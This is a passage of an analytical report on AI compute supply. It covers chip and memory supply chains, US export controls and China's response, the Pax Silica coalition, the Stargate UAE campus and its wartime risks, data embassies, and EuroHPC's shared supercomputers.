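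Scale-dependent methods would weaken the feedback further, because a new method helps less if nobody can train a bigger model with it. Davidson expects only a small effect, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, and compute grows only a little in that time. In his example, the new methods are 3.3 times as efficient on the larger 2026 budget and 2.5 times as efficient on the old one.

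The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in autumn 2026. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop a further speed-up, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions, but noted METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

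Anthropic was also buying more compute during this time, so its speed-up doesn't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. Its analysis of bottlenecks might help settle that, but the company removed it from the published version. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

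## The chip supply chain and the American-led coalition around it

AI developers need chips however efficient their methods are, and no country can make an advanced AI chip by itself. Nvidia designs the H100 in the United States. TSMC manufactures it in Taiwan with Dutch, Japanese and American machines, then combines it with memory that usually comes from South Korea. Several governments could therefore cut off everyone else's supply. The United States has used this power against China since 2022 and is now trying to bring the other countries in the chain into a coalition called Pax Silica.

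### From design to server

| Step | Leading companies | Home countries |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Other production machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
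| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Taiwan, United States |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron | Taiwan |

Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to TSMC, which builds up each chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer, and other machines etch the pattern and fill it with material. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs roughly $200 million and produces the light by firing a laser at drops of molten tin. The H100's processor is so large, at 814 square millimetres, that only about 60 fit on a 300 mm wafer, and some of those will have defects.

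The processor also needs fast memory, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to generate each token. If the parameters take up 40 gigabytes, an H100, which reads 3.35 terabytes a second, can generate at most 84 tokens a second for a single user. The H200 has essentially the same processor but reads 4.8 terabytes a second, which raises the limit to 120.

High-bandwidth memory reaches these speeds by stacking eight or more memory chips, with thousands of wires running through the stack. In advanced packaging, TSMC places the stacks and the processor side by side on a thin sheet of silicon, which holds far more wiring than a circuit board could. Companies such as Foxconn then build the finished modules into servers.

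Phillips-Robins and colleagues call ASML, TSMC and Nvidia a chokepoint where governments can influence who gets compute. The United States itself depends on foreign chip manufacturing. It uses about a quarter of the world's chips of all kinds but fully manufactures only about 10% of those it needs, according to a presidential proclamation in the Federal Register (2026).

### Why memory and packaging ran short

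Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory in large volumes, and they cut investment when memory prices collapsed in 2022 and 2023, before AI demand rose sharply. High-bandwidth memory also takes more factory capacity to make. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of it needs about three times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. This is partly because one bad layer can ruin a whole stack, so if 1% of layers fail, about 11% of twelve-layer stacks fail.

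A wafer yields only a third as many gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory as of ordinary memory. A company that moves 10% of its wafers from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory loses a tenth of its ordinary output and replaces only a third of the lost gigabytes, so the AI boom's demand for high-bandwidth memory has made memory scarce for phones and laptops as well.

SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all its memory output for 2026. Samsung raised the price of a 32-gigabyte memory module from $149 in September 2025 to $239 in November, Reuters reported. The research firm TrendForce expected contract prices for ordinary memory to rise further, by more than 50%, in the first quarter of 2026.

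New memory factories take years to build. Micron started work on one in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first wafers in mid-2027. Chip designers then have to test the memory before they accept it, so factories started during the shortage will do little to relieve it before 2028.

Packaging capacity can grow faster, since the plants are simpler. TSMC roughly doubled its capacity in 2024 and planned to double it again in 2025. But the packages are getting bigger. An H100 has one processor and five working stacks of memory, while a Blackwell chip has two processors and eight stacks, so each sheet of silicon yields fewer packages. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging prices. The price of renting an H100 rose from about $2 an hour in January 2026 to nearly $3 in August. That is consistent with a shortage of new chips, though growing demand from AI agents would also raise rents.

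### American chips and Chinese electricity

China generated a third as much electricity as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They cite an estimate that the American grid added only about 50 GW of steady generating capacity between 2000 and 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said that the company's biggest problem is power rather than a surplus of chips.

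The table combines their generation figures for 2023 with Epoch AI's estimates of each country's share of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025. It assumes each H100 equivalent draws 1.4 kW all year.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated | 4,300 TWh | 9,500 TWh |
| AI chips, in H100 equivalents | about 14 million | about 2 million |
| Electricity to run them all | about 172 TWh | about 25 TWh |
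| Share of generation | 4% | 0.3% |

Chinese chips do less work per watt, but even if they needed three times as much power, they would use less than 1% of the country's electricity. China has more trouble making the chips than powering them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that its AI chip production probably reached only 1% to 4% of the American level in 2025 and expect 1% to 2% in 2026, counting chips by American designers as American. China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014, but it can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so its factories have to print fine patterns in several passes with older machines. This takes longer and causes more defects.

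In theory, the United States and China could solve each other's problem. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times discussed this in a November editorial, *'US data, computing in China' is more than just a tongue-in-cheek phrase* (2026). The phrase comes from an online joke that American companies that can't build data centres at home should build them in China. The editorial cites estimates that a 100 MW project takes about 12 months in China, compared with more than three years in the United States, and costs $5.5 million to $6.5 million per megawatt instead of $8 million to $12 million.

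The estimate of the American timeline looks too long, since Carnegie's researchers put the average at 24 months. In their financial model, opening a 100 MW site a year earlier would still be worth about $540 million, and cheaper construction would save another $150 million to $650 million. But American companies can't ship their best chips to China, and the editorial calls the idea "far from reality". It attributes this to Washington's restrictions, though few American companies would want to keep their most valuable models in a Chinese data centre even without them.

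### What the United States restricts

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls, which cover chips, chipmaking machines and, since December 2024, some high-bandwidth memory. A company can break the rules without shipping anything from the United States. The German company Bosch agreed in June to pay $36 million for sending Huawei foreign-made sensors and software that came under American rules, according to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026). Applied Materials paid $252 million, twice the value of the chipmaking machines it had sent to a blacklisted Chinese customer through South Korea.

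President Trump loosened one control in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. In January BIS began reviewing license applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets several conditions, including a cap on shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers. The chips also have to pass tests in the United States on their way from Taiwan to China, and Washington charges a 25% tariff when they enter the country.

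China then restricted imports of chips that Washington was willing to sell. The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry* reports that officials told companies to pause purchases and considered requiring buyers to take a quota of Chinese chips as well. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Each company could reportedly buy up to 100,000 under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside mainland China.

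By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). They would add about 30% to China's compute. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show only $2.4 billion in sales of such chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, enough for about 70,000 chips at the H100's launch price. The rest may have been sold in earlier quarters, or the 600,000 figure may be too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China but didn't give a reason.

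### The November 2026 rule

Chinese companies could also get American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. BIS had advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because no chip or software went to the customer. The think tank IFP forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

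On 19 November BIS published a rule to close this route. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Linked data centres count as one. If an operator won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes the supplier knew, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains.

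The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates this by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s, close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

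That many chips would draw only about 1 MW. At 40% of their peak speed, they would take more than ten years to finish the example run of 10^26 FLOP, but could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in five months. A Chinese company could also try to rent smaller numbers of chips at several unconnected sites. These would be hard to combine for one large training run but quite useful for inference.

The rule also covers chips already abroad. An operator that starts selling restricted access after installing them needs permission, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt. So are data centres in the United States, which means a Chinese developer can still rent chips in Texas.

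Exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt. The rule also tightens checks on factories and packaging companies that might make advanced chips for Chinese designers.

The legal basis of the rule restricting remote access to advanced AI chips is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had asked Congress for a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. The law firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government, since BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

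### China's response

Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed. China had suspended a ban on exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. It could have retaliated simply by letting the suspension expire as scheduled on 27 November, but the ministry extended it on 24 November.

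The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* describes this as waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Both governments had reasons to preserve their trade truce. Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and China's summary of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Trump suggested Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced.

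Opponents of the controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that they help Chinese chipmakers by removing their competition. Investors seemed to agree in November. The day after BIS released the rule, shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, rose by as much as 9%, while shares in the AI developers MiniMax and Z.ai fell more than 6%. But China limits imports even when Washington allows them, and it already requires new chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. It would presumably pursue independence even without the controls, though perhaps less urgently.

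### Pax Silica

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads Pax Silica, a partnership of governments on AI supply chains. Its members want to depend less on rivals, mainly China, for minerals, chips, energy and data centres.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | First meeting, in Washington |
| January 2026 | The UAE becomes the ninth signatory |
| March | Helberg announces a consortium of investors |
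| 23 June | The European Union, Germany and Greece join |
| 25 June | 35 signatories endorse a declaration on AI opportunities |
| 15 November | Ten members sign the San Francisco Declaration |

The first nine signatories were Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States, according to Varghese's *Major move*. By June there were 21, counting the EU as one, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists India, the Netherlands, Argentina and Kazakhstan among the newcomers. Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all the best chips, isn't on the list. A wider group of 35 signed the June declaration. The National calls them countries, but ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) reports that they included industry representatives.

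Members have made few measurable commitments. In June, ABC Color described the alliance as resting so far on declarations of principle. In the San Francisco Declaration, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), ten governments agreed on why sensitive technologies and infrastructure need protection and decided to set up working groups. The five proposed groups cover regulation, the use of AI in important industries, supply chains, secure logistics hubs, and security. Neither the EU nor any member state signed the declaration, so the signatories don't include the Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced lithography machines.

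The practical projects are small or still at an early stage. One is Pax Pass, which would speed members' shipments of AI equipment through Panama by checking and approving cargo in advance. Saeed Al Hajeri, a UAE minister of state, expected membership to bring faster American approval of his country's investments, according to The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica initiative in a boost to AI goals* (2026). The UAE's licence-free access to American AI chips, however, comes from a separate agreement with Washington.

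### Carnegie's plan for a larger coalition

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call Pax Silica a good first step, but think it may focus too much on the Gulf states when it comes to data centres. They propose a loose network of democracies, without a formal organisation, that would combine four things the United States lacks or may run short of:

- **Sites.** Canada has hydroelectric power, northern Europe has wind and a cool climate, and Australia has sun. Spreading data centres out also makes the whole network less vulnerable to an attack or accident.
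- **Public consent.** Voters may accept data centres more readily if other countries are building them too.
- **Electricity.** The United States, its allies and India together generate nearly three times as much as the United States alone, and well over what China does.
- **Capital.** Europe's listed companies are worth about $18 trillion, and Norway's state fund is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's.

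Governments would approve one another's projects faster, invest jointly in critical minerals, and share safety research and reports of AI incidents. The researchers say their aim is to keep democracies ahead of China, not to speed up AI as a whole. They think a clear lead would reduce the pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety.

The electricity total is a poor guide to how many data centres the coalition could power. A German power station can't supply a site in Virginia, and data centres in Germany are slow to open. Allies would add usable capacity only where a site could connect to power quickly. France, for example, has identified four sites near power stations that it says could connect almost immediately.

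In July 2026, at the NATO summit in Ankara, the United States, Japan and South Korea signed a memorandum on building small modular reactors in other countries, starting in the Indo-Pacific. These reactors produce about 50 to 300 MW each, so one of the largest could power two clusters like the one in the example. But the United States is contributing just over $10 million, for project development and a training centre, and The Sociable notes that the State Department's announcement doesn't mention data centres. The memorandum is evidence that the three countries' nuclear industries complement each other, but not that the countries plan to share compute.

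### The case against relying on Washington

An ally that builds its AI industry on American chips risks Washington changing the rules. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted countries into tiers for chip exports. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and it formally repealed the rule in November 2026. A data centre built under one policy may need replacement chips under the next.

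Phillips-Robins and colleagues call allies' worries understandable but argue that American technology, capital and leadership remain indispensable. This explains why allies might have to accept the risk, but doesn't reduce it. Their argument about hosting is more useful to an ally. A country with data centres on its soil can tax and regulate them, and if it could credibly threaten to take even a few percent of the world's compute offline, others would have to consider its interests. But the threat would weaken over time, because the host would still need new chips and updated models from abroad.

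The terms are also unequal. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and a day later BIS announced that exporters would need licences to send advanced chips there. An American cloud company that meets the reporting requirements can still equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, but a Singaporean competitor needs one. Exempting companies by nationality gives American ones a commercial advantage, whatever the purpose, although American officials can reply that smuggling to China is a real problem.

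Some members have more bargaining power than Singapore. American chip designers need Dutch lithography machines and Korean memory, and the Netherlands and South Korea could ask for secure access to finished chips in return. Pax Silica's published commitments don't include such an exchange.

Joining also risks angering China, a major trading partner for most members, which controls much of the world's mineral processing. The San Francisco Declaration includes a promise to cooperate on enforcing controls over sensitive technology, although Helberg presents the coalition as a way to pursue opportunities rather than impose restrictions. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are open about wanting to outcompete China. They argue that allies could reduce their exposure by investing together in mineral processing. But new mines and refineries take years to build, and members would remain vulnerable to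 Chinese export bans in the meantime.

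## Gulf energy and American chips: the Abu Dhabi campus

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has gas, sunshine, nuclear power and money but can't make AI chips, while American companies have the chips but not enough sites with the power to run them. In May 2025 the two governments agreed on an exchange and announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 GW of AI data centres, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls the largest outside the United States. A week later, OpenAI and its partners announced the first part, a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE.

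### The 2025 agreement

| Contribution | Provider |
|---|---|
| Construction | G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company |
| Electricity | Nuclear, solar and gas plants in the UAE |
| Chips | Nvidia |
| Ownership of the chips | Probably G42 |
| Operation of Stargate UAE | OpenAI and Oracle |
| Network and security equipment | Cisco |

Most of this comes from the partners' joint statement, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), which also names the investment company SoftBank as a partner. Epoch AI inferred who owns the chips in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

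The UAE also promised to build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as its own, according to a White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) describes this as an extra dollar in the United States for every dollar in Abu Dhabi. Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE to cost $37.9 billion. At the same cost per gigawatt, the full 5 GW would cost about $190 billion, and the matching investment would be the same amount. But the UAE had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, so it may have planned to invest some of the matching money there anyway.

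The campus will need a lot of electricity, even for a country known for abundant energy. At full capacity it could use as much as a quarter of the UAE's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. Running at 5 GW all year, the campus would use 44 TWh. Barakah, the country's only nuclear plant, generates about 40 TWh a year and already has other customers. The UAE therefore has to build new power stations, and for any gas plants it will have to compete with American buyers for scarce turbines.

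The campus's compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, expects UAE government agencies and businesses to be customers of the campus. The UAE also agreed to cut its AI ties with China, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times.

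### Licences for the chips

In May 2025 the US and UAE governments discussed letting the UAE import 500,000 of the best chips a year until 2027, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* called this a guaranteed quota, but Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) described it as a draft that could still change. Epoch AI's figures imply that each chip in the campus's first phase needs about 2 kW, so each year's imports would have filled about 1 GW of data centres.

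Washington then approved exports in much smaller steps. The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that the first licences, in October 2025, covered several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. They came only after the UAE had made concrete plans to invest in America. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that the licences went to American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating.

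G42 received its own approval on 19 November 2025, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). Under the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the company could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements. Those chips would use about 70 MW, or a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first phase.

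In July 2026 a new rule exempted a short list of buyers from individual licences. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) lists these buyers as the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft. Every other buyer in the country still needs a licence, although the Commerce Department promised a favourable review for MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

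G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't define this phrase. It could mean anything from a new holding company in Delaware to American ownership. If G42 didn't comply, it would have to apply again. The UAE's national AI company therefore has less secure access to chips in the UAE than Microsoft does.

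G42 manages the security conditions through what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, which Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* describes as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines. After a March 2026 meeting, the State Department said the system was already operating, and it tied further chip access to "demonstrable security compliance", according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

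### What is running

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have announced that any part of Stargate UAE was running. *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (Kamel, 2025) gave the original date for the first 200 MW. In September 2026 the target was "this year". Epoch AI's page, updated on 18 November, lists the site as under construction with no working capacity.

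That listing is weak evidence, since Epoch AI's latest satellite image is from November 2025, when two buildings were partly finished. Epoch's forecast that both would be operating on 1 December 2026 relies on a comparison with a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman, which is more than a year late. Land clearing in Abu Dhabi began in June 2025, so if the buildings open in December, construction will have taken about 18 months.

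The first phase would have about 253,000 H100 equivalents, nearly the same size as the cluster that reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt in January 2028, with 2 million H100 equivalents. Running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, they could perform about 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, though the partners mention inference but not training in their statement.

### The war of 2026

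In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that threatened Stargate UAE and showed its supposed location on a map. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location, which had not been public. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had attacked.

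G42 and other state-backed companies took steps to protect their workers at the height of the war and kept building, according to the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). But the war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which made it harder to import building materials. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also expect higher wages for engineers willing to work there. Many ordinary insurance policies don't cover acts of war, and by one estimate they cite, the price of separate war cover rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million per $100 million insured.

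One financial model estimates how the war might affect a 100 MW site in the UAE. Without a war, such a site would be worth 3.5% more than one in the United States.

| | Short war | Long war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | 6 months | 1 year |
| Extra construction cost, excluding IT equipment | 10% | 20% |
| Yearly war insurance, as a share of capital cost | 0.5% | 1% |
| Value compared with an American site | 1.7% lower | 7.8% lower |

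In the long war, the UAE drops from first to sixth among the ten countries. By a rough calculation, the drop comes from delay, insurance and construction costs. A year's delay reduces a site's value by about 5.4%. At Epoch AI's prices, 100 MW of data centre costs $3.8 billion, so insurance at 1% comes to $38 million a year, or about 3% of the site's value over twelve years. Higher construction costs take off about another 2%.

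The insurance assumption looks generous to the UAE. The reported wartime price was 5% of the insured sum, five times the rate used in the model even for a long war. If that price covered a full year and an owner insured the whole site for twelve years, the premiums would total about $1.6 billion in today's money, or 15% of the site's value. Premiums will presumably fall if the fighting stops, and owners can insure less than the full amount, though they would then bear the rest of the risk themselves.

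### Spreading out the campus

In September, six people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the UAE was revising them. The first phase would go ahead on the original site with more protection, while the rest would probably become a network of data centres around the country. Officials were considering putting some of these centres underground, and those with the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also included drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, and backup power and cooling. G42 said that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

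Spreading the buildings out limits how much one attack can destroy. A single 100 MW building and its chips are worth billions of dollars, and an attack on a shared substation or cooling plant could stop many buildings at once. But every new site needs its own power line and air defences, and tunnelling is slow. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take. A delay of more than a couple of months would erase the UAE's lead over the United States in time to power.

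### The case for hosting abroad

G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to turn from "an energy exporter" into "an intelligence exporter". In The National's *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (2026), he says that American partners come to the country "because we are able to deliver now". He said this in late October, after the flagship project's original deadline had passed.

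The idea is still economically attractive. By the Carnegie model's American figures, a gigawatt of AI data centres spends about $660 million a year on electricity and earns about $23 billion in its first full year. Much of that revenue goes on chips, which at Epoch AI's prices would cost Stargate UAE around $7 billion a year if it replaced them every four years. The UAE earns most of the rest only if a UAE company owns the chips and rents stay high.

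The main attractions for American companies are power and capital, which would ease the grid queues and cash shortfalls they face at home. The UAE's matching investment also funds data centres in America.

Proximity to users is a weaker argument for the site. The partners stress that nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 km of the campus. Light in a fibre-optic cable travels about 200,000 km a second, so a round trip between Mumbai and Abu Dhabi takes at least 20 milliseconds, compared with about 130 between Mumbai and Virginia. That difference of about a tenth of a second matters for a voice call or a robot, but hardly for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer.

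### The case against

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries may increasingly target data centres to harm their rivals. The March attacks showed that this is possible. American sites could also be attacked, but they are much further from Iranian drones.

Diversion to China was the main worry in 2025. Smuggling the chips out of Abu Dhabi would be difficult because Nvidia installs them in racks of 72. G42's 35,000 chips would fill fewer than 500 racks, which an inspector could count in a day. It is harder to detect a Chinese company using the chips remotely by renting them through an intermediary. Preventing this depends on checking customers' identities and on the operator keeping honest records.

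The operator's honesty also affects the risk of surveillance. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the company that builds the data centres has close ties to the state's security services. OpenAI and Oracle are supposed to run Stargate UAE, which should let them control who can see users' data, but anyone with physical access to the servers has more ways to attack them. OpenAI describes its programme of foreign data centres as "rooted in democratic values". Phillips-Robins and colleagues would prefer democracies to host the build-out, and warn that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for repression.

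Training models at home and using Abu Dhabi only for inference would not remove these risks. A data centre can't run a model without a copy of its parameters, so a thief could steal a finished model there as easily as at the site that trained it. A developer could limit the damage by serving only older models from the Gulf, but customers would notice the difference.

American companies would also depend on the UAE government, which could cut the power, raise taxes or change who may use the site. This risk looks manageable for OpenAI. If its compute kept quadrupling every year, Stargate UAE's 2 million H100 equivalents would be about 7% of its total at the start of 2028. The UAE depends more heavily on the US government, which decides whether G42 can buy chips after April 2027 and whether anyone in the country can replace chips that wear out. This imbalance probably makes a deliberate shutdown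 by the UAE unlikely, but it would not protect the campus from a missile attack by a third country.

### Digital embassies

Other governments may want to use Gulf data centres without putting their citizens' records under UAE law. One proposed solution is a digital embassy (also called a data embassy), which is all or part of a data centre located in one country but under another's legal control. The two governments sign a treaty in which the host promises that its police and courts will not enter the premises or demand the data. The host still provides the building, electricity and guards.

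Estonia has had such an arrangement with Luxembourg since 2017. Its servers there hold backups of important state records, so the government could keep working after an invasion or a large cyberattack. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021.

An AI embassy would let a country with little power or few chips run models abroad under its own law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law for this in April 2025. Under its simplest option, a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use. Other options would let a company operate the site, or would apply a foreign country's law to particular customers' data in an ordinary data centre. The data embassies publicly known to be operating store records, and large-scale AI embassies seem not to have got beyond drafts and declarations. Stargate UAE isn't an AI embassy, since neither OpenAI's announcement nor the partners' statement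 gives a foreign government legal control over any part of it.

Data sent to an AI model is also harder to protect than a backup. Estonia can encrypt its records and keep the keys at home, but the computer running a model has to decrypt a request to answer it. Some recent chips keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor, which helps, but the client then has to trust the chip's designer.

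A treaty with the host country doesn't bind the United States. American export rules still apply to the chips, and the 2018 CLOUD Act lets American authorities order American cloud companies to hand over data they store abroad. A country that used a digital embassy run by Microsoft in Abu Dhabi would be protected from UAE courts but not from American ones. A treaty also wouldn't have stopped the drone attacks in March.

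### The French campus

In February 2025, three months before the American deal, France and the UAE agreed to develop "virtual data embassies" and to build a 1 GW AI campus in France. They put the investment at €30 billion to €50 billion. In May, MGX, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the French AI developer Mistral and Nvidia presented a plan for a 1.4 GW campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris.

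For the campus in France, the UAE supplies capital but no energy. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, and in 2024 it exported about 89 TWh more than it imported. A 1.4 GW campus running all year would use 12 TWh, or about 14% of that surplus. France can therefore supply the energy from existing power stations, while Abu Dhabi has to build new ones. The site would still need a large grid connection and American chips, but it is well out of range of the war in the Gulf, and European law would protect users' data.

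The partners planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and open the first part in 2028. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues still listed France's gigawatt-scale projects among future plans, and expected them "at best" to match what the industry's leaders had built years earlier. Amazon's site in Indiana passed 1 GW in 2026, about two years before the French campus is due to open.

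## EuroHPC: supercomputers shared by European countries and Canada

France and its neighbours began buying supercomputers together long before the plan for Fouju. They do this through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (HPC stands for high-performance computing), founded in 2018. Researchers and companies in any participating country can apply to use the machines. Canada became the 39th participant on 30 October 2026.

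### Who pays, who hosts and who gets the time

EuroHPC is a joint undertaking, a body that the EU creates by regulation to fund one task jointly with national governments. It has a budget of about €8.2 billion for 2021 to 2027. The European Commission and the participating countries sit on its governing board, according to OKDIARIO's *Es oficial* (2026). The participants include all 27 EU members and several other countries, among them Norway, Switzerland, Britain, Israel and Turkey.

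EuroHPC buys and owns the largest machines, and national computing centres run them. The EU pays up to half the cost and the host country pays the rest, sometimes with partners. They share the computing time in the same proportions. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in western Germany, cost about €500 million. The EU paid half, and the German government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia paid a quarter each. EuroHPC therefore gives out half of JUPITER's time to users from all participating countries, and Germany gives out the other half. At LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, a group of countries paid the national half of the cost and divides the matching half of the computing time according to what each contributed.

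Researchers apply through an open call with fixed closing dates, and academic users pay nothing. Each applicant names a machine, describes the project and requests a number of chip-hours. Specialists check that the software will run well on the machine, and outside experts assess the science. The governing board then approves the list of winners. By November 2026 it had approved winners for twelve rounds of the regular call and eight rounds of a call for very large projects, judging by the decisions in EuroHPC JU's *Documents*.

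Start-ups usually go through an AI factory, a supercomputing centre whose staff help companies prepare data and train or adapt models. EuroHPC JU (2026) counts 19 of these, plus 13 "antennas", which are support offices linked to a factory elsewhere. Small companies get the help free.

JUPITER has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s, which provide 210 million chip-hours a year. Countries have no fixed quota of EuroHPC's half, but if it were divided equally among 39 countries, each would get 2.7 million chip-hours a year, slightly less than the 2.8 million used for DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

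### JUPITER and a company's site

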